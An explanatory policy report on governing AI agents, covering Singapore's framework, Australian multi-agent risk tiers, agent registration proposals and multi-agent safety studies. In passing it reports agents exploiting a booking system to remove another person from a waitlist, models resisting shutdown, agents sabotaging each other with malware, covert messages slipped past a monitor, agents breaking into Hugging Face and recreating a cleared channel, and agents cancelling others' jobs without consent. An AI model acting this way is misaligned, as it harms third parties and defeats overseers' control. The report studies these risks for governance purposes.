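IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a check, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain price. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

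People cannot check everything a fast agent does, and those who get too many approval requests may start granting them without reading them. Tencent's coding agent reduces the load by reading files freely but asking before it edits them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is very good.

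### Developers, deployers and users

Under the framework, the deployer has most of the responsibility. Its senior managers decide what agents may be used for, its product teams build and test them, and its security teams look for weaknesses. Staff who use the agents must follow the company's policies and report problems.

The deployer should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Users may have to double-check the agent's information. Employees need enough practice to do essential work themselves if the agents fail.

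The guidance treats model developers mainly as suppliers. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as records of each tool an agent uses. If a supplier reveals too little, IMDA suggests finding another or giving the agent less access. This advice suits a large bank, but a small shop can hardly renegotiate OpenAI's terms, so realistically it can only restrict the agent or do without it.

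### Several agents in one organisation

Companies can arrange agents in a sequence, put them under a supervising agent or let them work at the same time and pass tasks to one another. IMDA warns that a company may lose track of how many agents it has. Agents may also misunderstand one another or pursue conflicting goals. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds that an agent responsible for protecting revenue then blocks.

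The suggested controls are messages with fixed fields instead of free text, limits on shared memory, and tests of the agents both separately and together. One test is to have an attacker take over one agent and see what happens to the others. These controls work best when one organisation can inspect the whole system. IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder when agents belong to different organisations, but offers few remedies.

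### Australia's three tiers

That problem is the main subject of a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an AI research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers:

1. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
2. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents operate under agreed rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace.
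3. In open environments, agents meet without a central authority, although some of their owners may voluntarily adopt common standards.

The tier depends on the weakest set of rules shared by any two agents that interact. A company can therefore change tier without noticing. For example, a customer might send an agent to talk to a customer service agent that the company built to talk to people. The company then no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

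Reid and colleagues give an example of a purchase that goes wrong, extended here to include a third agent for payment. A company's purchasing agent negotiates with a sales agent for server hardware, and a bank's payment agent transfers the money. A manager authorises $20,000, realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. But the purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay $18,000.

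The buyer's side of this already exists. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though the suppliers still use people.

### The purchase under one organisation

In the first case, all three agents belong to one corporate group, which makes its own servers and has its own bank. The agents have no reason to cheat one another, so the main risks are misunderstandings and errors that spread. Cemri and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination. For example, if the purchasing agent left out the delivery address, the sales agent might guess it. An order form that rejects blank fields would prevent this.

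The payment agent might also send the $18,000 just because another agent asked. To prevent this, it should check the current limit immediately before paying. If the payment still went through, the group could cancel the order, return the money and read all three agents' logs to find the mistake. The group could also have tested the agents together beforehand.

Adding another agent to check the deal would be a limited safeguard, because language models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Human checks can fail too, so Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the work that human reviewers check, to see how many they catch. This would also show whether a low rejection rate in Singapore's system was due to reliable agents or inattentive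 reviewers.

### The purchase under shared rules

Now suppose the buyer, the supplier and the bank are separate companies trading through an online marketplace. The sales agent has a reason to get the highest price, so it might lie about another customer's offer. The agents may also use the same term differently. For example, "delivery date" could mean when the servers leave the warehouse or when they reach the buyer. Malicious instructions hidden in one agent's message could spread to the others.

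The $18,000 mistake is now harder to fix because the supplier may already have shipped the servers. The buyer can no longer cancel the deal on its own or inspect the sales agent, so it depends on the marketplace to define important terms, make both agents confirm the final deal, provide a cooling-off period and settle disputes.

The marketplace can also require joint tests and a shared record in which each company signs its own entries. A signature shows that a company stands by an entry, but the entry may still be false. However, a day's cooling-off period removes much of the advantage of agents that can agree a deal in seconds.

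### The purchase in an open environment

Finally, suppose the purchasing agent finds an unfamiliar supplier online. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. One fraudster could create dozens of fake customers to recommend the supplier. Shared systems for checking agents' identities and reputations might help, but they are still immature.

The buyer can narrow the agent's job, for example by letting it collect quotes but not place orders. This is much safer but gives up some of the benefit of using an agent. Nobody can require the supplier to take part in joint tests, keep a shared record or accept a cooling-off period.

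The bank's controls can still apply, because the buyer has a contract with its bank. Payment networks also have their own rules. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. A deal can therefore fall in the open tier while its payment is covered by shared rules. The buyer should set its spending limit with the bank as well as in the purchasing agent, since the bank's limit applies in all three tiers.

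| What the buyer needs | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a payment above the limit | Yes | Yes, if the bank checks the current limit | Yes, if the bank checks the current limit |
| Inspect or correct the sales agent | Yes | No, only the supplier can | No, only the supplier can |
| Test all three agents together | Yes | If the rules require it | No, only with a simulated supplier |
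| See a record of the whole deal | Yes | If the companies combine their logs | Its own part, and perhaps the bank's |
| Undo the deal | Yes | Through a cooling-off period or dispute process, if there is one | Only if the supplier agrees or a court orders it |
| Stop a misbehaving sales agent | Yes | The marketplace can suspend it | No, the buyer can only stop dealing with it |

### What advice can do without a regulator

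Advice works best when an organisation that ignores it bears the consequences. A company whose agent overspends loses its own money, so it has good reason to set limits. The Singapore framework also saves smaller firms from working out those limits from scratch, and gives customers and insurers something to ask about.

There is little evidence yet on how far the guidance reduces accidents. Most of IMDA's case studies describe a company's controls without measuring their effect. Dayos, for example, saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but its case study gives no error rate. A trial by Google and Singapore government agencies is more informative because it found faults. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details, sometimes because it acted as if it had to use all the information it had.

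Voluntary advice is much weaker when someone else bears the harm. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, an agent trying to book a gym class in one Australian case found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent's user may not have minded, because the harm fell on someone else.

Price collusion is a clearer example, because the companies that deploy the agents profit from it. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in German petrol markets with two or three sellers after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no direct way to communicate. A company that voluntarily stopped its agent from colluding could earn less. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require all participants to use the controls. But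 a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also gains from high prices, so competition authorities would still have to watch for collusion.

Companies also have little reason to publicise their own failures. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly record harm that is already public, and miss the subtler failures that companies find internally. A regulator could require confidential reports and publish the lessons without naming anyone. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say whether Australia should require such reports.

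Singapore has started to go beyond advice. On October 14, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents and announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports. Accreditation could help a deployer choose a competent tester, but it does not oblige anyone to hire one. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said testing individual applications could not deal with every risk, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*.

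The government is also reviewing its existing rules. Digital minister Josephine Teo listed tighter regulatory oversight among the possible safeguards for more dangerous uses, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore released separate AI risk guidelines for banks in October, so the payment agent may get closer supervision than the other two.

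### What only model developers can fix

A deployer can restrict an agent but cannot retrain the model underneath it. Developers mostly train models to deal with one user at a time, so models are poor at keeping several people's information apart. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tests, even when given explicit privacy instructions. A deployer can keep each customer's data in a separate session, but an agent that coordinates several people needs information about all of them.

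Monitoring also depends on developers. Many controls for agents assume people can read a model's reasoning, but training a model for better performance can make its reasoning harder to follow. Reid and colleagues note that Anthropic reported this problem with Fable 5. A deployer could switch to another model, but this would not help if the other leading developers had also chosen performance over readable reasoning.

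Singapore asks little of developers on these points. Senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told parliament that frontier companies were welcome to take more responsibility for finding risks early and adding safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. The EU already requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. Singapore could introduce a similar requirement and have developers also share the results of any tests with several agents. Before giving an agent access to its bank account, even a small deployer would then know what the developer had tested.

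## Identifying and registering individual agents

A company that meets an unfamiliar AI sales agent online usually cannot tell who operates it. China's filing system and the EU database would not help, because they record services and products rather than individual agents in operation. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) includes a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents in the legal infrastructure that AI needs. Anyone designing such a system must first decide what counts as one agent.

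### What would one registration cover?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem of identifying individual agents with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service running on GPT-7 and sends out a group of small Qwen models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection. Claude and its 17 copies could be counted as one agent or as 18.

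A register of models would not show who is responsible for a particular agent, because many agents run on the same model. A register of running copies would be more exact, but some copies last only seconds, so most entries would soon be out of date. It is also unclear whether an entry still describes the same agent after the developer updates the model and the user rewrites the instructions.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that can serve as an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent set up with particular instructions and tools, the process running on a particular computer, and the authority a person or company has delegated. Delegated authority matters most for legal responsibility because it can be traced to someone a victim can sue.

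Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. It could show that all 18 Claudes worked for one household, without anyone having to decide how many agents they were.

They also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the agent as well as its owner. Owners often cannot foresee or prevent what an agent does, just as Walmart cannot prevent every crime by an employee. But the penalty has to fall on the right target. For example, punishing one identical twin will not deter the other if the twins do not care about each other, and if they share a goal, one can take the blame while the other carries on.

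Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down. Those models resisted more often when told that the computer held their only copy.

### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. The register would list the A-corp rather than each agent, so 17 copies of Claude, for example, would not need separate entries. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

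Under the A-corp proposal, registration could start as voluntary, but the law should eventually require it. Any agent taking economically significant actions would have to work through a registered A-corp and present its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers' identity. A business that did not check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents could lose access to banks and payment networks, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. People acting for themselves would have no new duties.

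A purely voluntary register would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with the car's operator. Some businesses would also rather not know whom they are dealing with.

The A-corp is a good answer to the thin identity problem, but victims might still go unpaid. Owners would normally have limited liability, so if an A-corp with $1,000 caused $1 million in damage, the victim might recover only $1,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company had too little capital, but the victim would have to litigate that too. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would be simpler.

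The argument about thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect those in charge of an A-corp to share control only with agents that have similar goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, the survivors would behave like coherent agents that respond to fines.

This might work for an agent that manages a warehouse for years, but it is much less convincing for one that finishes its job in twenty minutes and then has no use for assets. Arbel and colleagues provide an online simulation of how models respond to legal penalties, but it does not come close to showing how a market of competing A-corps would behave.

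### Bonds and built-in rules

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level register kept on a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a set of defined attributes and offers legal protections in return. Full registration requires someone to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and to adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

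The bond would help with the A-corp that has only $1,000. Werbach expects the records to make an insurance market possible, which would sustain the system without a government mandate. That may work for businesses that want customers to trust their agents, but a fraudster has little reason to post a bond.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register AI systems and datasets as "legal objects", each tied to at least one identified person or company. The paper's definition of an agent includes a copy an agent makes of itself and a group of agents acting together, so either could presumably have its own entry.

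Each object would come with "smart legal instruments", which are contracts or other legal rules that software checks whenever the agent acts. For example, an instrument could block any order above $10,000 or any sale that broke that day's export rules. Software can easily check a price limit, but it would struggle with a duty to take "reasonable care". Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the scheme's limits and say it still needs testing in practice.

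| Scheme | What is registered | What the record holds | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | A company run by AI agents | Owners, identifier, cryptographic keys and possibly each agent's permissions | The company can own property and be sued, and its owners can lose their stake |
| Werbach, basic | An agent | A unique identifier | The legal system can recognise the agent |
| Werbach, standard | An agent | Identifier and defined attributes | Legal protections |
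| Werbach, full | An agent | The same, plus a bond and a dispute contract | Money for claims and an agreed way to settle disputes |
| AULA | An AI system or dataset | The responsible person or company, and the rules that apply | Actions lead back to that person or company, and the agent's authority can end |

### How an agent would prove its authority

These schemes all need much the same technology. In the Australian report's server purchase example, a manager lowers her agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000.

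1. The company gets an identifier for its agent. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority checks the application, and a certificate authority then issues a digital certificate, which the agent has to renew periodically. *SAGA* (2025) builds the user's name into the agent's name and ties the agent to a particular device.
2. The company gives the agent a token, a signed digital permission that might allow it to buy servers for up to $20,000 until Friday. The seller's software checks the signature and the limit. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it can pass on the same authority or less, but never more.
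3. The agent's software signs each action using the token. If something goes wrong, investigators can see which token authorised the purchase and who issued it.
4. When the manager lowers the limit, the company cancels the first token and issues another for $10,000.

Cancelling a token works only if the seller or the bank checks whether the token is still valid. Short-lived tokens reduce the risk that a cancelled one is accepted, because a token that expires after five minutes can be misused for five minutes at most. Cancelling a token also does not stop the agent, which can keep running and use any other access it has.

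Step two gets difficult when agents delegate to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one service act for a user on another, handles a single delegation well. But no standard is in use for checking a long chain of delegations. Otsuka and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

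The keys that sign tokens are also an attractive target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A national register of agents would need very strong protection for its own keys.

Another weakness is that a copied agent may keep the original's credentials. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would tie each identity to a security chip whose key nobody can extract. Someone who wanted a thousand identities would then need a thousand devices. But the draft also accepts virtual chips, which cloud companies can create in software, so creating many identities may cost less than the draft suggests. Agents without a chip could still register at a lower level of trust.

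### NIST's standards work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to adapt existing identity standards to agents. Its February 2026 concept paper received more than 600 responses, and a post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), followed in August. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warned against letting agents use their owners' passwords, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. It also described agreeing on a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, so that people do not have to approve each one.

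*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 27, 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. Its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology cannot fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

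None of this is binding, although the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and government purchasing. NIST's AI centre, the former CAISI, has also issued ten voluntary practices with two security agencies for responding to incidents during training and testing. One is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That advice might have helped OpenAI when it restarted its tests after the July outage.

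### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would give NIST a year to publish standards for organisations that deploy agents. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists four things they would cover:

- finding every agent on an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous inventory;
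- verifying who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitoring agents for data theft and for behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

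Under the bill, each organisation would keep its own inventory of agents, and there would be no public register. An inventory could help a hospital find an agent that an employee had installed without permission, but the hospital's patients could not use it to find out who was behind an agent that contacted them.

The bill would add a deadline and some purchasing power to work NIST has already begun. Finding undeclared agents may be the hardest part, since NIST's principles mostly describe how to manage agents an organisation already knows about. Some of the bill's supporters would benefit from it. Infoblox, which sells network services based on the domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system.

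The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from Mark Warner, would register the companies that provide agents instead of the agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that providers would certify to the Federal Trade Commission that they meet duties on privacy, data use and cybersecurity. In return, large platforms would have to let registered providers' agents work on their sites. This market access may persuade more companies to register than Werbach's legal protections would. There are also far fewer providers to track than agents. But a provider's registration would not show which customer had sent a particular agent.

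### Objections to registering agents

A register could enable surveillance by letting a government see what people's agents buy, read and book. In AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose addressing this with identifiers that work like licence plates. An independent registry would record who was responsible for an agent, but businesses dealing with the agent would not know who that was. The agent could also use a different identifier with each business, making it hard for them to combine their records.

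Arbel and colleagues make a similar comparison with credit cards, where the merchant sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows who the customer is. This fits badly with their plan to disclose who owns each A-corp, since a shop could look up the owner. A better rule would publish the owners of commercial A-corps and keep private individuals' names sealed unless a court ordered their release. Even then, a hacker who broke into the registry could expose everyone in it.

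Cost is a bigger problem for the businesses that must check the register than for the register itself. Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check would take well under a second, but a small shop would still have to install the software and could be liable if it failed. They suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This is a sensible place to start because banks already verify their customers, but it would probably miss the home internet agent in their story.

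Evasion is harder to deal with. Criminals will not register their agents, and NIST warns that agents running on people's own computers are hard to track in a central register. Mandatory checks would hinder unregistered agents that need to buy something or open an account, but would do little against agents that break into systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

The A-corp proposal would not require people to have credentials, so a dishonest operator could also tell its agent to pretend to be human. Preventing this would mean asking people to prove that they are human, which brings back the worry about surveillance. NIST regards distinguishing people from agents in consumer services as an open problem.

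Registration may also give false assurance. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. The record may also contain little information about the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a voluntary blockchain register that is already in use. An entry can start without any description of the agent, and its owner can transfer it to someone else. A fraudster could therefore potentially buy an entry with a good reputation. Transfers should trigger a new identity check, and customers should be able to see when the last check took place.

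Desai and Riedl (2026) question whether the law needs to treat agents like human representatives. They argue that ordinary software design already controls agents, arguably better than the law controls people. One example is the bank's spending limit in the server purchase. The law can also assign responsibility without a register. A reader commenting in AI Frontiers cites Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, which assigns responsibility based on what a company does with a system.

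These are good reasons not to register every agent, and a spending limit at the bank will usually prevent more harm than an entry in a register. But a victim cannot invoke a liability rule without knowing which company sent the agent. Credentials are therefore most useful for agents that can seriously harm strangers, such as those that move money or control vehicles.

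## Rules for networks of agents

A credential can show who owns an agent, but several agents can cause harm together even when none of their owners has done anything obviously wrong. Rules for these cases have to cover the group as well as its members. So far, work on such rules consists mainly of proposals and experiments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that the protocols agents use to communicate still lack the governance layer that some researchers consider necessary.

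### General ability from narrow agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI".

In one example, a network of agents produces a financial report. One agent divides up the job. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes a report that none of them could have produced alone. With enough kinds of specialist agents, a network might be able to do almost any cognitive task, much as a company can do things that no single employee can.

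Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to push in this direction, because businesses often choose a cheap specialist over the best general model. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice at first, because nobody would have set out to build an AGI. It might not trigger legal requirements either. Ten specialist models trained with 2 × 10^24 operations each would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, whatever they could do together.

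The claim that a network will reach AGI before a single agent does looks weaker than it did in December 2025. The paper based it partly on the limits of single agents, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's president has since suggested that one model may already be AGI. Coordination between agents does not always improve results much, either. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. But the case for rules doesn't depend on whether a network or a single agent reaches AGI first, since very capable agents will also interact with one another.

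### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, two models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One was trained on the US rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

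**Conflict** occurs when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it to different programming languages. Some sabotaged the others with self-replicating malware.

**Collusion** is cooperation that people do not want, and it is usually secret and harmful to someone else. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time by making small changes to ordinary text. The Hugging Face attack also involved collusion, since OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone.

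The EU's Code of Practice lists all three as possible sources of systemic risk, but a remedy for one can make another worse. A rule requiring agents to announce their plans would help the drivers but also help petrol stations fix prices. Training involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a supervising agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, which is useful in a team but dangerous when the team is attacking someone.

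### When a team shares one goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the teams had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The agents' targets were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

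Teams generally caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about five points for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a regulator could not predict a team's safety from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

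The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The coders worked on their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program. Teams that noticed missed cases were also less likely to try to fix them. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence but not proof, because it rests on correlations and on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

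Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program.

A sensible rule would therefore require a company that runs its own team of agents to test the assembled system, as Singapore already advises, and to give someone authority over all of it. Peer review alone should not be enough. But the study doesn't show how much a hospital should spend on catching sepsis, because it treats the single agent's choice as the standard. It also covers only Claude models.

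### When agents serve different people

A safety lead is harder to appoint when the agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that acted for everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another:

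| What users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
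| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | Stricter booking instructions |
| A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About half as often as the coordinator | About twice as often as the separate agents | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The agents failed in different ways. Many agents that shared a computing budget did nothing, especially in large groups. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between about four and seven times per run. Groups where this happened usually completed more valuable work, so a regulator that looked only at total output would have approved of them even though the affected users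 might have objected.

In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order. But in a third to a half of cases, that agent had not seen the message before placing the order. Putting a lead in charge of checkout made little difference. On a second attempt, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded with a lead, compared with 46% with no change. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

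This favours rules for platforms over a general duty to appoint a lead. A booking site can make every agent read its messages, whoever built the agent. The rule would have to suit the setting, though, because more communication is not always better. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another did better than those that could, probably because they still had shared patient notes.

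Neither study shows how often these failures happen in real deployments. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that users' requests would clash, and nobody lost real money or appointments. The coordinator works better as a benchmark than as a policy, because competing companies are unlikely to let one agent see all their plans. Language models judged whether agents had consent and whether they made false claims, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. Similar tests could be expensive for a regulator, because running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

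### Controls built into a market

Tomašev and colleagues would build many safeguards into the market where agents deal with one another. This market would be a "sandbox" whose operator controls what goes in and out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, explains that a sandbox can be sealed off from the human economy or open to it. A sealed sandbox is safer, but its agents are of little use because they cannot affect the outside world.

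*Distributional AGI Safety* therefore favours a monitored gate for each kind of input and output, with human approval before payments and other outside actions.

The paper proposes ten controls on the market, along with standards for individual agents, monitoring and outside regulation. A few of the market controls are specific enough to start building:

- **Fees for harming a shared resource.** An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate text makes searching it slower and less accurate for everyone. The market would charge more for text that closely resembled existing entries.
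- **Bonds.** An agent would deposit money before taking on a high-stakes job, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.
- **Registered roles.** An agent registered as a data analyst, for example, could use only the tools and data that a data analyst needs.

Even these lack important details such as the size of the bond. Other controls are little more than goals. The market would reward agents for following safety principles, but the paper does not explain how to measure this reliably. The market would also restrict any group of agents whose abilities grew too fast. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a jump in benchmark scores or in the number of new agents, but they do not say how large a jump should trigger the restriction. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

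The scheme also depends on agents having to use the market. That could work for an online marketplace with agreed rules, the middle of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues describe, but agents that meet on the open internet have no operator to charge them fees. A central operator would also be a tempting target for attack, since anyone who took control of it could switch off the safeguards.

### Stopping a network before finding the cause

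One of the ten controls is the circuit breaker, which automatically slows or stops activity. Its best precedent comes from financial markets. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms reacted to one another in a feedback loop. According to Hammond and colleagues, more recent studies concluded that high-speed algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

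Prices began to recover after trading in an important futures contract paused automatically for five seconds. US exchanges now generally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close. Neither pause requires anyone to know who caused the fall or whether they broke the law. Regulators can investigate that afterwards. Researchers were still analysing the algorithms' role seven years later.

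A similar rule for agents would help because today's institutions assume that oversight at human speed is sufficient, a problem that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) identifies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with higher fees or limits on how often particular agents can act. In a serious case, the operator would pause all but essential activity until someone had worked out what was wrong.

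But an exchange can see every order placed on it, and a sudden price change is an obvious sign of trouble. Agent networks often have nothing like this. From outside, a thousand agents breaking into a company might look much like a thousand testing its software with permission. Agents may also find another way to communicate after a halt. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared its agents' first message board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. A halt also cannot recover stolen data, and it could do harm if the agents were managing a hospital's appointments.

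Agents could also learn the threshold and stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore hide the exact triggers from participants and keep changing them. This would make evasion harder, but a company that lost a day's business to a halt could hardly challenge a rule it had never seen. A fair compromise would be to publish the kinds of activity that can trigger a halt and let a court see the exact figures afterwards.

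### Paying for harm that a group causes

A halt can limit the damage but does not compensate anyone. A victim normally has to show who caused the harm, which is hard when several agents were involved, as Nugteren points out.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow from company law, as the A-corp proposal does. They suggest treating a group of agents as a single entity, so that a victim would not have to prove which agent was at fault. This is fairly simple when one company owns all the agents, but much harder when agents from several companies work together briefly, because the group has no assets of its own and it may be unclear which agents belonged to it.

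One solution is to let the victim recover the full amount from any company involved, and leave the companies to divide the bill among themselves. This is good for the victim but could ruin a small firm whose agent played a minor part. A court could reduce this risk by capping the share owed by companies that had followed recognised safety standards.

Insurance could spread the cost more widely. Tomašev and colleagues propose basing premiums on the risk of an agent's role and letting insurers keep an agent out of the market if it lacks adequate controls. The insurer would then have some of the power of a licensing authority and a financial reason to use it carefully.

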